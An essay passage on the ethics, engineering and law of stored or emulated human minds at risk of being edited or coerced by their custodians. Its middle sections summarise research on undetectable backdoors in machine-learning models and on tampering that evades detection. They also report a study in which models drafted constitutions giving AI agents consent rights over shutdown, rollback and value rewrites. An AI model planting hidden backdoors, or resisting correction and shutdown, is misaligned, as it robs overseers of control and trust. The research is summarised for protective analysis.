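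Greg Egan's story "The Walk", collected in *Axiomatic*, describes a more extreme case. An executioner offers his victim a brain implant that will make him accept the executioner's philosophy and so come to terms with his own death. A victim who used it might die contented, but that wouldn't give the executioner a right to kill him.

Philosophers have raised similar doubts about what people want after years of having very little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called desires like the fox's adaptive preferences. They make the third premise doubtful. A woman who has never had the chance to go to school may sincerely say that she doesn't want to, but that doesn't show that keeping her out was fair.

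One way to recognise an adaptive preference is to restore the missing option and see whether the desire for it returns. This might not work on the engineer. The archive could have edited her so thoroughly that she would stay even if she were free to leave, and she would then pass the test.

But the investigator would be wrong to ignore the engineer. Serene Khader, who has written about adaptive preferences among poor women, warns against treating deprived people as unable to make their own choices. The engineer may think clearly about almost everything in her life. The investigator can respect her decision to stay without agreeing that the archive was entitled to edit her.

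The second premise depends on whether the history of a desire matters. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed herself. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now want the same things for the same reasons. Mele thinks Ann's devotion to work is autonomous and Beth's isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to shape her own values. Frankfurt disagreed about the importance of history. He thought that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it.

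Derk Pereboom makes it harder to distinguish manipulation from ordinary life. He tells four versions of a story in which a man named Plum commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first version. He sees no relevant difference between each version and the next, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth either.

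Pereboom's argument is about whether anyone deserves blame. Someone could agree with him that nobody does and still refuse to enforce a contract against a woman whose employer had secretly drugged her before she signed it. The archive would therefore need more than the reverse of his argument, which is that the engineer's choices should count because ordinary people's choices do, even though genes and upbringing shaped them.

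Even if Frankfurt is right and the engineer's new desires are fully hers, the archive's conclusion doesn't follow. The argument could show at most that it is permissible for her to do the work. A stranger who met her years later might be free to hire her at a fair wage, but the archive would be profiting from its own wrong, like a man who drugs a woman into loving him and then points out that she wants to marry him.

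The fourth premise leaves out the depositor. Steve Petersen has defended designing artificial people who want to serve, such as a robot that enjoys doing laundry. In his view, the robot could live well by doing what it wants, and humans didn't choose their basic desires either. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object that designers should give a mind with human-level moral standing enough self-respect to appreciate its own value, and enough freedom to question the values they gave it. One of their examples is a conscious spacecraft designed to want to die by flying into the sun. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status as willing servants would violate their autonomy.

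These writers disagree about minds that had no wishes before somebody designed them. Petersen's robot never wanted to do anything but laundry, whereas the engineer wanted to build bridges and stay away from the archive, and the archive removed those wishes because they were in its way. Somebody could therefore accept everything Petersen says about the robot and still condemn the archive. If Bales is right, the archive's edit is hard to defend even if the edited engineer counts as a new person.

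Earlier wishes don't always override later ones. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. When he does ask in middle age, it is hard to say whether she should follow his earlier or later wishes. The engineer's earlier wishes have a stronger claim than his, because he changed through living his own life, while she changed because somebody who wanted her labour edited her.

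Rescuers still shouldn't force the edited engineer to change back, because she is awake and doesn't want to. If she is the depositor, they would be editing her against her will a second time, and if she is somebody else, they might be ending her life. They could restore the unedited engineer as well, but only if the archive kept the original file instead of overwriting it. Two women would then have a claim to the same name and the same daughter, which would be awkward but better than sacrificing either of them.

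### Consent before a rollback

If the engineer agreed to be edited or returned to an earlier checkpoint, it isn't clear whether her agreement would bind the woman who woke up afterwards. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, October 2026) suggests that AI systems drafting laws can overlook this problem. Ricaud and Galushko asked language models to write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents.

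In each session, a single model played every member of an assembly, which had a neutral secretary and five debaters: an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian and an expert on digital rights. Half of the sessions also included an authoritarian. The debaters proposed articles separately, reacted to an anonymous list of everyone's proposals, and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote a draft, and the debaters voted on each point. Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 sessions with models from six families and got 627 clauses.

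Rules about consent to modification appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions and in drafts from every family. One model copied the European Union's legal definition of consent almost word for word. Some clauses required an agent's consent before anyone could roll it back to an earlier state, merge or split it, rewrite its values or shut it down. Thirteen clauses from eleven sessions dealt with rollback, and several gave the agent a right to it. Another clause prohibited resetting an agent or purging its memories without its consent, except as a last resort.

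No clause addressed whether consent given before a rollback, a split or a rewrite still binds the agent that exists afterwards. Ricaud and Galushko explain that human rules about consent assume the person who agrees will survive the procedure. The models had adopted these rules without accounting for cases where that assumption might fail.

The drafts also generally allowed agents to modify themselves. Of the 49 clauses on this, 41 made it a right, none banned it, and only one limited it for the agent's own sake.

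The study provides little evidence of what AI systems want. The models were asked for rights and red lines, so their rules about consent are unsurprising. The secretary also had to fit everything into two to four articles, which left little room to address a difficult problem. Some of the models were small or already old when the study appeared. The omission of rollback is understandable because the models mostly recombined existing human law, which has had no reason to deal with it.

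Under the clauses, consent counts as permission, but a custodian might also want to use it as a promise. If the engineer agreed at sixty that the archive could restore her as she was at forty, the archive may have permission to do that, but the woman who wakes up at forty hasn't promised it ten years of work.

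## Technical safeguards

Technical safeguards are meant to limit what a custodian can do if he ignores the rules on consent, so it is useful to ask what each safeguard would still allow him to do.

### Splitting the key

If the archive encrypts the engineer's file and keeps the only key, the encryption protects her from thieves but not from the archive. If she gave the key to her daughter instead, the archive couldn't run her without the daughter's help, but the daughter might lose or sell the key.

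In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them rebuild it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. Suppose there are three holders and any two should be able to rebuild the key. The software treats the key as a height on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a random straight line through that point, and gives each holder another point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the holders get 11, 15 and 19. The holders of 11 and 19, which are two steps apart, can work out that the line rises by 4 and so started at 7. The holder of 11 alone can't work out the key, because a line through that point could start at any height.

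To require three shares, the software draws a parabola instead of a line. In general it uses

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*k*−1</sup>,

where *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a lone share doesn't even hint at the size of the key.

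Suppose the engineer gives one share each to her daughter, her lawyer, a charity, a university and the archive, and any three can rebuild the key. Three holders must collude to seize her mind. Three must also refuse in order to block her revival, because if only two refuse, the other three can go ahead. If each share has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least three, and with them the key, is

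10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. The table compares this with other schemes. Its last column assumes that each share has an independent 5% chance of reaching the same criminal.

| Shares needed | Holders needed to seize her | Refusals needed to block revival | Chance of losing the key | Chance of seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
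| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 27% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.003% |

Requiring only two of the five key shares makes the engineer easier to revive but also easier to steal. Four holders would have to refuse in order to block her revival, but any two could sell her, and the chance of seizure is nearly twenty times what it is when three shares are required. A depositor who feared Hanson's pirates more than permanent storage might require four shares and accept the 8% risk of losing the key.

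Even cryptographers can set the threshold for decryption too high. In 2025 their professional association, the IACR, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Yung was an experienced cryptographer who had co-written a description of extortion by encryption in 1996. The association will now require two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). It could hold its election again, but an archive that loses the key to a stored mind cannot make a new recording if the person has died.

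Over forty years the holders may also stop being independent of one another, for example if the charity merges with the university or the archive buys the law firm. To make theft harder, the holders can periodically replace their shares with a new set for the same key. A share stolen before the change won't combine with one stolen after it, so a thief has less time to collect three. This works only if the holders destroy the old shares. Some schemes also let holders check that their shares fit together, which matters if the archive handed them out, because it could have given everyone else unusable shares.

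With the key split, the engineer could leave encrypted copies with ten archives without the added risk that readable copies would bring. However, a thief could keep an encrypted file for decades and hope that someone breaks the encryption.

The holders can still make their own demands. Any three could demand a million dollars from the daughter for releasing their shares. If the holders rebuild the key on the archive's computer, the archive can save a readable copy of the mind and run it sixty times without asking them again.

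### Fingerprints and version records

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of digits that a standard program computes from a file. One common kind is always 256 bits long, even if the file is as large as a stored mind. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, changing a single bit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same fingerprint.

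When the engineer deposits her file, her lawyer could compute its fingerprint and keep it somewhere the archive can't reach. If the archive later deleted her memory of the lawsuit, the file's fingerprint would no longer match the one the lawyer kept. The archive could still make the edit, but not secretly, as long as someone outside the archive compares the fingerprints.

A mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not what changed or why. Repairing a damaged scan or converting the file to a new format would also cause one. An honest archive should therefore keep the damaged original and record every step of the repair, so that someone else could repeat it and get the same file.

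The fingerprint has to be taken before the data is edited. If the archive alters the data before a lawyer certifies it, he will certify the altered version. An unscanned preserved brain has no fingerprint, so whoever scans it has an opportunity to alter the data before one exists, which later custodians won't have.

A fingerprint can't reveal that the archive chose an older checkpoint, because that checkpoint matches its own fingerprint. To detect this, the lawyer would need a record of all her versions. Each entry could contain a checkpoint's fingerprint, the date, the engineer's digital signature and the fingerprint of the previous entry. If the archive removed or rewrote an entry in the middle, the next entry would no longer match the one before it.

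The archive could still cut entries off the end, leaving a flawless record that stops at age forty, and claim that the engineer never made another deposit. To prevent this, she could publish the newest entry or leave it with several outsiders. An independent service should also countersign the dates, so that someone who steals her signing key can't backdate a false entry.

Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copy history, and thinks they could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of experience. A custodian would then have about 105,000 versions a year to choose from. Storing a 256-bit fingerprint of each version would take less than four megabytes a year, so custodians would have little reason not to keep them.

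Such a record can show the daughter that a newer checkpoint existed, but she may still need a court to make the archive use it. The record also can't reveal trial runs.

### Protection while she is running

An ordinary computer has to decrypt a stored mind before it can run it. Whoever controls that computer can then read the person's thoughts, alter them, or return the person to an earlier state. Checking the file's cryptographic fingerprint beforehand doesn't prevent any of this.

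Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep out even the computer's owner. These processors can also attest to what they are running by computing a fingerprint of the loaded software and signing it with a secret key built into the chip. A remote user can then check both before sending any data.

The engineer's key-holders could set conditions by releasing their shares only to a processor that attests that it is running a program they have inspected. The program would run a single copy of the mind, accept no edits and never give out the key. The archive would have to request the shares again for each further trial run, and repeated requests would presumably lead the lawyer to ask why.

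Resets are harder to prevent. The archive might save the protected area's encrypted contents on Monday and load them again on Friday, which would erase four days of the engineer's life without anyone reading or editing her. The program would need a counter that the archive couldn't turn back, perhaps one that the key-holders keep, though the archive could still switch the machine off.

*TEE.fail*, a 2025 project by researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from the environments Intel and AMD offer for protecting whole virtual machines, SecurityWeek reports. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, even on fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) notes that two other attacks on such hardware had appeared only weeks before. The keys extracted in *TEE.fail* could also undermine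 Nvidia's equivalent protection and let an attacker run AI software with no protection at all.

These findings matter more for stored minds than for most data because the archive has physical access to the server, which a remote hacker lacks. With a stolen attestation key, the archive might be able to convince the key-holders that it was running the engineer in a protected area when it was running her outside one. Moving the machine to a building that someone else guards would help, but she would then depend on the guard.

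### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip's secrecy. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and whoever has the key can decrypt the result. A custodian who ran the engineer this way couldn't read her thoughts or search her memory for the lawsuit. He couldn't tell whether she had said yes in a trial run unless somebody with the key decrypted her answer.

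Computing on encrypted data can take thousands or tens of thousands of times longer than ordinary computing on today's processors, according to the IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. If a machine could normally run the engineer at human speed and encryption slowed it ten thousand times, she would get one second of experience every 2.8 hours. While her daughter aged forty years, the engineer would live through about a day and a half.

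Recent tests with language models show how slow the technology still is. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters took just under 100 seconds to generate each token, meaning a word or part of one. At that rate, a reply of 100 tokens could take almost three hours. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model took 94.5 seconds just to process a prompt containing 128 private tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip. With eight chips it took 25.3 seconds, which is less than four times as fast.

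Specialised chips may reduce the slowdown from computing on encrypted data. In March 2026 Intel demonstrated one called Heracles, which The Stack says does this around 5,000 times faster than Intel's best general-purpose processors. That nearly cancels a ten-thousandfold slowdown relative to those processors, but AI systems mostly run on chips that are already much faster.

These tests also make the problem look easier than it would be for a stored mind. Normally, as *Fiona* (2026) explains, a customer encrypts a question while the company's server holds the model's parameters in readable form. In the engineer's case, the parameters need to be hidden. *FAME* (2025) notes that most attempts to speed up encrypted computing leave the model readable, and addresses the harder case in which both the model and its input stay encrypted. Multiplying two encrypted quantities requires especially heavy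 computation, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026).

*Fiona* also assumes that the server follows the agreed procedure and only tries to learn what it can. A custodian might not follow the procedure. He could copy the encrypted engineer, reset her or switch her off without being able to read her mind. If he supplied her surroundings, he might also be able to lie to her about the date, as the operators in "Lena" do, though he could not see whether she believed him.

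### Finding an edit without the original

If nobody took a fingerprint of the original file and the archive has overwritten it, investigators could compare the engineer's memories with her letters and with what her daughter remembers. They could also look for reactions that her memories don't explain, such as a dread of lawyers with no lawsuit behind it. These checks might catch a clumsy edit. A slight increase in loyalty would be much harder to find, because nobody measured how loyal she was before.

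An archive might also hide a change that has no effect until someone triggers it. The engineer might behave as she always had until somebody spoke a particular sentence, and then sign any document put in front of her. AI researchers call a hidden response like this a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody could feasibly detect certain backdoors. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a program that judges loan applications, and the company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

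"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a method that uses digital signatures to put a backdoor into any model. An investigator who can only question the original and altered models cannot feasibly find even one question that they answer differently. Further training may not remove the backdoor. But the altered model's file differs from the original, so comparing it with a cryptographic fingerprint recorded at deposit would reveal the change.

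Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. An investigator can inspect every parameter and all the training data and still be unable to tell that the model has a backdoor. The company trains the model normally and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The model has a backdoor from the start, so there is no clean original to compare it with.

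The builders of an emulation might be able to edit the mind while filling gaps in the scan. If the first fingerprint were taken after that, later checks against it would not reveal the edit. For training a machine-learning model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together so that only one of them needs to be honest. Either precaution might also work for filling gaps in a scan.

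The proofs don't show that all edits are undetectable. They assume, as most cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The stronger proof doesn't cover large language models, let alone brains.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes how investigators can reconstruct a secret rule that an attacker has trained into a model solely through labelled examples. An investigator with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover a good approximation of the rule. Any rule too hard to learn this way would also have been too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

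However, the investigator needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and the archive is unlikely to provide them. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a model's parameters, which Kaneko says other researchers did in 2024. A custodian who edits a stored file writes to it directly, so the proof offers little protection against him.

### Whether an edited mind would notice

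The engineer might realise for herself that something was wrong. Nobody can test this on an edited human mind, but researchers have altered the internal states of language models and asked the models about the changes.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice when a thought is inserted into their processing. To find the internal pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, just before it answered a request for information about bread. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern specific to bread. Lindsey told the model that a thought might be inserted, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything.

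Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that did about as well as any in the study, noticed and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. This test used 50 randomly chosen words, inserted at the strength and place in the network that worked best. The model had to report the intrusion before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't infer the intrusion from its own output. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to notice anything.

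The hint made a big difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the insertion. In one of the failures with the original question, the model denied detecting a thought and then immediately mentioned the ocean, the concept Lindsey had inserted. An edited engineer might similarly deny that anyone had edited her mind while praising the archive unprompted.

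A model's ability to detect inserted concepts also depends on its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports tests of 500 concepts on models whose parameters anyone can download. At one setting, Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of insertions with no false alarms. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. An earlier version, from before Google trained the model to act as an assistant, reported an insertion about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

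In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar increase without changing the model. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and the model's sensitivity to insertions rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an insertion, they found signs of it in the model's internal activity, though these signs faded in the last layers. Investigators who could read the engineer's activity might therefore learn more than by asking her. But if training can raise a mind's ability to notice tampering this much, a custodian could presumably lower it.

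Researchers also dispute what the models notice. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which an odd prompt, rather than a change to the model's activations, pushed it towards a concept. Four models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish prompts from tampering. They may have been reacting to anything unusual. If so, such reports would be of little use to the engineer, who would wake up inside a computer decades after her death and find nearly everything unusual, whether or not her mind had been edited.

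Inserting a thought may also just make a small model more inclined to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers about inserted thoughts with its answers to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that insertions could push both towards "yes". Lindsey found no such effect when he checked Opus 4.1. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by asking which of ten positions in a text the researchers altered, and all three models tested did better than the 10% expected from guessing. However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something happened without reliably identifying what it was.

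Even if all the positive results hold up, they are weak evidence about whether the engineer could detect an edit. In these experiments, researchers temporarily insert a pattern while the model runs, and the rest of the network may react to it as foreign. A custodian who edited her file would change the network itself before she woke, including whatever part of her might have noticed. If he deleted a memory, there would be no foreign pattern to detect. Human brains may also differ from language models in ways that make edits easier or harder to notice. Singh and colleagues point out that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour, so the engineer could feel sure that she had or hadn't been edited and be wrong either way.

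## Legal and institutional safeguards

An archive that can't read or edit a stored mind can still keep it switched off until somebody meets the archive's demands. To prevent this, people who plan to be stored need to arrange, before they die, for someone outside the archive to have the power to withhold its money or take it to court.

### Paying in advance

In the early years of cryonics, living relatives paid for storage in instalments. Alcor recounts that this system failed and that a number of patients lost their chance of revival as a result. Of the seventeen people in the records up to 1973, only one is still in storage. After one of the first companies went bankrupt, its successors collected the full payment at the start and covered their expenses from the interest. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* compares this arrangement to the way cemeteries fund the upkeep of graves.

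The engineer could pay for her revival in the same way. If revival in forty years will cost $100,000 in today's money, and her deposit grows by 3% a year after inflation and storage costs, she has to deposit about $31,000. If it grows by 1%, she needs about $67,000. Nobody knows what revival will cost, so she could easily guess wrong, and a shortfall would give the archive a reason to ask her to work.

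Money alone doesn't oblige anyone to revive the engineer. Under Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement*, Alcor guarantees nothing, but it must use its best efforts to revive a member once it judges in good faith that it can do so satisfactorily and that revival is "economically practical". Alcor's *Frequently Asked Questions* quotes different contract wording, under which Alcor must attempt revival when it judges this to be in the member's best interests. The second wording would protect the engineer better, because a greedy archive could call her revival impractical until somebody offered more money, but it would struggle to argue that ten years of forced labour was in her interests.

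Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* give Alcor wide discretion. It can change the terms with thirty days' notice and transfer the contract to someone else. It has no fiduciary duty to the member, meaning no legal duty to put the member's interests first, and the contract gives outsiders no right to enforce it. Unless it commits wilful misconduct, Alcor can stop preserving someone regardless of what that person wanted.

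These terms are understandable for a charity that can't predict what revival will involve or which relatives will sue. They don't suggest that Alcor wants to bargain with its patients, but a worse organisation that took over the contracts would have the same freedom.

### Restoration directives

Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* is a form on which members choose whether to preserve the whole body or only the head, what should happen if the brain is badly damaged, who gets any leftover money, and whether Alcor may publish their names. The form has no question about the terms on which they would be willing to wake up.

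The engineer could use a restoration directive to state in advance which conditions she would refuse. She might rule out any contract for more than two years of work, as she experiences them, any trial run whose memories the archive discards, and the restoration of any version of herself except the latest. She could also name someone outside the archive who may relax these limits if they turn out to be foolish.

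Medical law gives refusals more force than requests. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors must respect a valid advance refusal of treatment, but a patient can't use an advance statement to make them provide a particular treatment. If courts took the same approach to stored minds, the engineer's refusal of a ten-year contract could bind the archive even though her wish to be revived didn't. She would still need the prepaid contract to make the archive revive her.

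However, a patient who refuses a treatment doesn't get it, and the engineer doesn't want to refuse revival. Her directive should therefore cancel the forbidden terms but not the revival. If an archive woke her and got her to sign a ten-year contract, she would be awake and owe it nothing under that contract. The archive would also have little reason to ask her sixty times, since a court wouldn't enforce her "yes" no matter how many times she was asked. The directive wouldn't protect her from a custodian who wanted her passwords, because he could use them without going to court.

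A directive binds only those who agreed to it, and the organisation that preserves a brain may not be the one that eventually restores it. In property law, some restrictions on land bind later buyers who knew or should have known about them. A law could attach directives to stored minds in the same way, so that a firm buying the engineer's file would also be bound by the limits she set.

### Alcor's Patient Care Trust

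Alcor keeps the money for its patients in trust, partly so that nobody can spend it on something else when funds are short. The Patient Care Trust Agreement (Alcor, 1997), which Alcor made irrevocable two years later, sets out the trust's purpose, which is to care for patients until somebody can revive them. Once Alcor considers revival feasible, the trust must spend "whatever amounts of money are necessary" to revive patients and return them to society, provided this doesn't endanger those still in storage. The trust is meant to keep enough money to revive everyone.

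The agreement's definition of revival requires the patient to be "legally alive, functional, and independent", and Alcor has to help revived people reach that condition. An engineer who was awake but bound to an archive's machines for ten years would not be independent. Spending trust money on a revival that stopped there would arguably go against the trust's purpose, which even a unanimous vote can't change.

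Five trustees control the spending. Alcor's directors elect them, but only one trustee may be a director and none may be an employee. They serve without pay and must have signed up for cryopreservation with Alcor, so they will probably depend on later trustees.

At least three of the five trustees must also be relatives or partners of someone in storage, or have been similarly close to them. Alcor lists Fran Finney, whose husband Hal has been stored there since 2014, as one of the trustees. If Alcor can't find enough suitable relatives, up to two temporary trustees can fill the gaps for a year at a time, with the unanimous approval of the directors and the other trustees. That could leave only one of the five with a loved one in storage.

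This rule gives the trustees a reason to want revival, but it has limits. A trustee cares most about her own husband, and might approve an expensive early attempt to revive him. Relatives also die, and a great-grandchild who meets the requirement may feel little for an ancestor she knows only by name. The engineer's daughter could have a reason to keep her mother in storage if she had inherited the house and feared having to give it back.

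For tax and liability reasons, a second trust has held most of the investments since 2018. Three of its five trustees must be Alcor directors, which makes it less independent than the first. Its account held about $16.4 million at the end of 2022, down from $18.9 million a year earlier. If Alcor had 250 patients and each revival cost $100,000, reviving everyone would cost $25 million.

### If the people in charge prefer to keep the money

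Unpaid trustees gain little by hoarding money they can't spend on themselves. Alcor, however, decides when revival is feasible, and the trust reimburses it for the cost of care. Its staff could therefore keep their jobs by always judging that revival is not yet feasible. But Alcor also has a financial reason to revive every patient, because it would then receive whatever remains in the trust.

Alcor mainly argues in its finance *FAQ* that nobody there would want to delay revivals, because successful ones would make cryonics more credible and let staff rescue their friends and improve their own prospects. It adds that after the first revivals, the public would see delay as denying patients medical care, and Alcor might face lawsuits or even charges of unlawful imprisonment.

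That argument is persuasive for the first patients but less so for the last ones, who might be badly damaged and have no living friends. The threat of a lawsuit also depends on somebody being able to sue on their behalf.

Some members leave money in a personal trust and use part of it to encourage Alcor to revive them. They can promise Alcor a percentage of the trust's assets on revival, pay it between 1% and 5% every year, or do both. Alcor concedes that a large bonus would also encourage it to try risky methods.

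Yearly payments can outweigh a bonus for revival. Suppose the engineer's trust holds $500,000, pays the archive 2% of that every year until she wakes, and then pays a bonus of 20%. The trust also covers the cost of reviving her. At 5% interest, $10,000 a year forever is worth $200,000, while the bonus is worth at most $100,000. The archive would make more money by never reviving her. Cutting the yearly payment to 0.5% would reduce its value to $50,000 and make prompt revival more profitable.

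She should also delay the bonus until an independent person confirms that she is awake, well and free to leave. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes a lawyer, Mark House, who appoints a "trust protector" to decide whether revival has happened. House treats the revived person as legally different from the one who died, partly because people can't be the beneficiaries of their own trusts. Peggy Hoyt, an estate planner in Florida, considers them the same person.

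An archive could exploit this disagreement by telling the engineer that she is too different from the depositor to own the depositor's savings but similar enough to owe ten years of work. A court should make the archive choose one answer and apply it to both the savings and the work.

### Rescue bargains at sea

Prepayment and directives help only those who arranged them. For everyone else, the law would have to decide what a custodian may charge, as it has long done for rescuers at sea.

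In 1903 an English court refused to enforce a bargain that a ship's captain had made while his vessel was in danger. The *Port Caledonia* had dragged her anchors towards another ship, the *Anna*, and a tug's master offered the captain a choice of "£1,000 or no rope". The captain agreed to pay, but the judge awarded the tug £200 instead.

Article 7 of the 1989 Salvage Convention, a treaty on rescue at sea, gives courts a similar power. They may cancel or change a contract if someone signed it under the influence of danger and its terms are unfair, or if the payment is far too large or too small for the work. If this applied to stored minds and the finder revived the engineer on harsh terms, a judge could replace those terms with a fair price. Under the convention, salvors also normally earn nothing unless they save something, and they can lose their payment if their own fault made the rescue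 necessary. If these rules applied too, a custodian who destroyed the other copies of the engineer could not claim payment for saving her from the shortage he had caused.

But the convention treats ships and cargo differently from people. A salvor can claim a reward from the owner of a ship and keep the ship in port until the owner provides security for the payment. Under Article 16, the people whose lives he saves owe him nothing. He may get a share of the reward for saving the ship, and British law also allows the government to pay for saving lives when the property saved is worth too little.

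In this comparison, the engineer is a passenger, even if she resembles cargo while stored on a disk. Treating her as cargo would be dangerous because the convention caps a salvor's reward at the value of what the salvor saved. Her life is worth so much to her that the cap would barely protect her. Charging her nothing would follow the rule for passengers most closely, but a ship spends little extra to pick up a swimmer, while someone has to cover the engineer's $100,000 cost. If no government or charity will pay, asking her to repay the actual cost is a reasonable compromise.

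### Work as repayment

The 1956 Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery covers cases where a debtor pledges his own labour, or that of someone under his control, as security for a debt. It defines this arrangement as debt bondage if the reasonable value of the work doesn't go towards paying off the debt, or if the length and nature of the work have no defined limits.

Ten years of work worth $500,000 in exchange for a $100,000 revival would probably meet the first condition, since $400,000 of the work's value would not go toward the debt. A contract that let the archive keep adding charges and extending the engineer's service would meet the second. Even a five-year limit would have to cover both calendar time and the time she experiences. The words about someone under the debtor's control might also cover a custodian who borrowed money and pledged the engineer's labour to the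 lender.

A contract could avoid both conditions and still trap her. If her work went towards the debt at a fair rate and ended after four years, it might not count as debt bondage, but she might still be unable to quit after one.

The US Supreme Court decided *Bailey v. Alabama* in 1911. Alonzo Bailey had agreed to work on a farm for a year at $12 a month and took $15 in advance. He left after little more than a month without repaying it. Alabama law treated this as evidence that he had intended fraud from the start, and a rule of evidence prevented him from telling the jury what he had intended. The trial court fined him $30 plus costs. As he couldn't pay, he faced 136 days of hard labour.

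The Supreme Court ruled that the Alabama law violated the ban on involuntary servitude. Bailey might still owe the money, but the state couldn't use criminal punishment to make him work it off. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed, arguing that if the labour contract was fair, the state could encourage people to keep it, and fear of punishment was just one more reason to do so.

An archive's lawyer could use Holmes's argument. The same court gave the best reply in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), explaining that the right to leave is a worker's main defence against bad treatment. An employer whose workers can't quit has little reason to treat them well, even if the original contract was fair. This reasoning applies strongly to an engineer whose employer can also slow down her thoughts.

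An archive can hold the engineer just by pausing her, without the police and jail that Alabama needed to hold Bailey, so a law against punishing debtors would have to cover private hosts too. It should forbid them from pausing, slowing, isolating, editing or resetting her to make her work or pay.

### A capped cost and no control

Together, these laws suggest that a custodian may recover the reasonable cost of a revival, up to a cap, as an ordinary debt, but may not take control of the person as security for it. No court has applied these laws to a stored mind.

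The cap has to cover failures. If each attempt costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *d* of the people revived never pay, a custodian breaks even by charging

*C* / (*p*(1 − *d*)).

For a revival that costs $100,000 and succeeds three times in four, the charges are:

| Revived people who never pay | Break-even charge |
|---|---|
| None | $133,000 |
| 10% | $148,000 |
| 20% | $167,000 |
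| 40% | $222,000 |

The table shows how much the engineer's freedom to leave costs. An archive that could force everyone to pay could charge each person $133,000. If a fifth leave without paying, the others must each pay about $33,000 more. This seems a small cost for a law under which nobody wakes up as a captive, and a public fund could cover it.

An archive whose prices were based on its own costs would have a reason to exaggerate them. The economist Andrei Shleifer suggested in 1985 that a regulator could instead base each local monopoly's price on what similar firms spend, so that a firm would gain nothing by padding its own accounts. This could work for archives even if each held the only copy of every mind in its care, because storing different minds takes the same machines and electricity. It would fail if the archives agreed to exaggerate their costs together.

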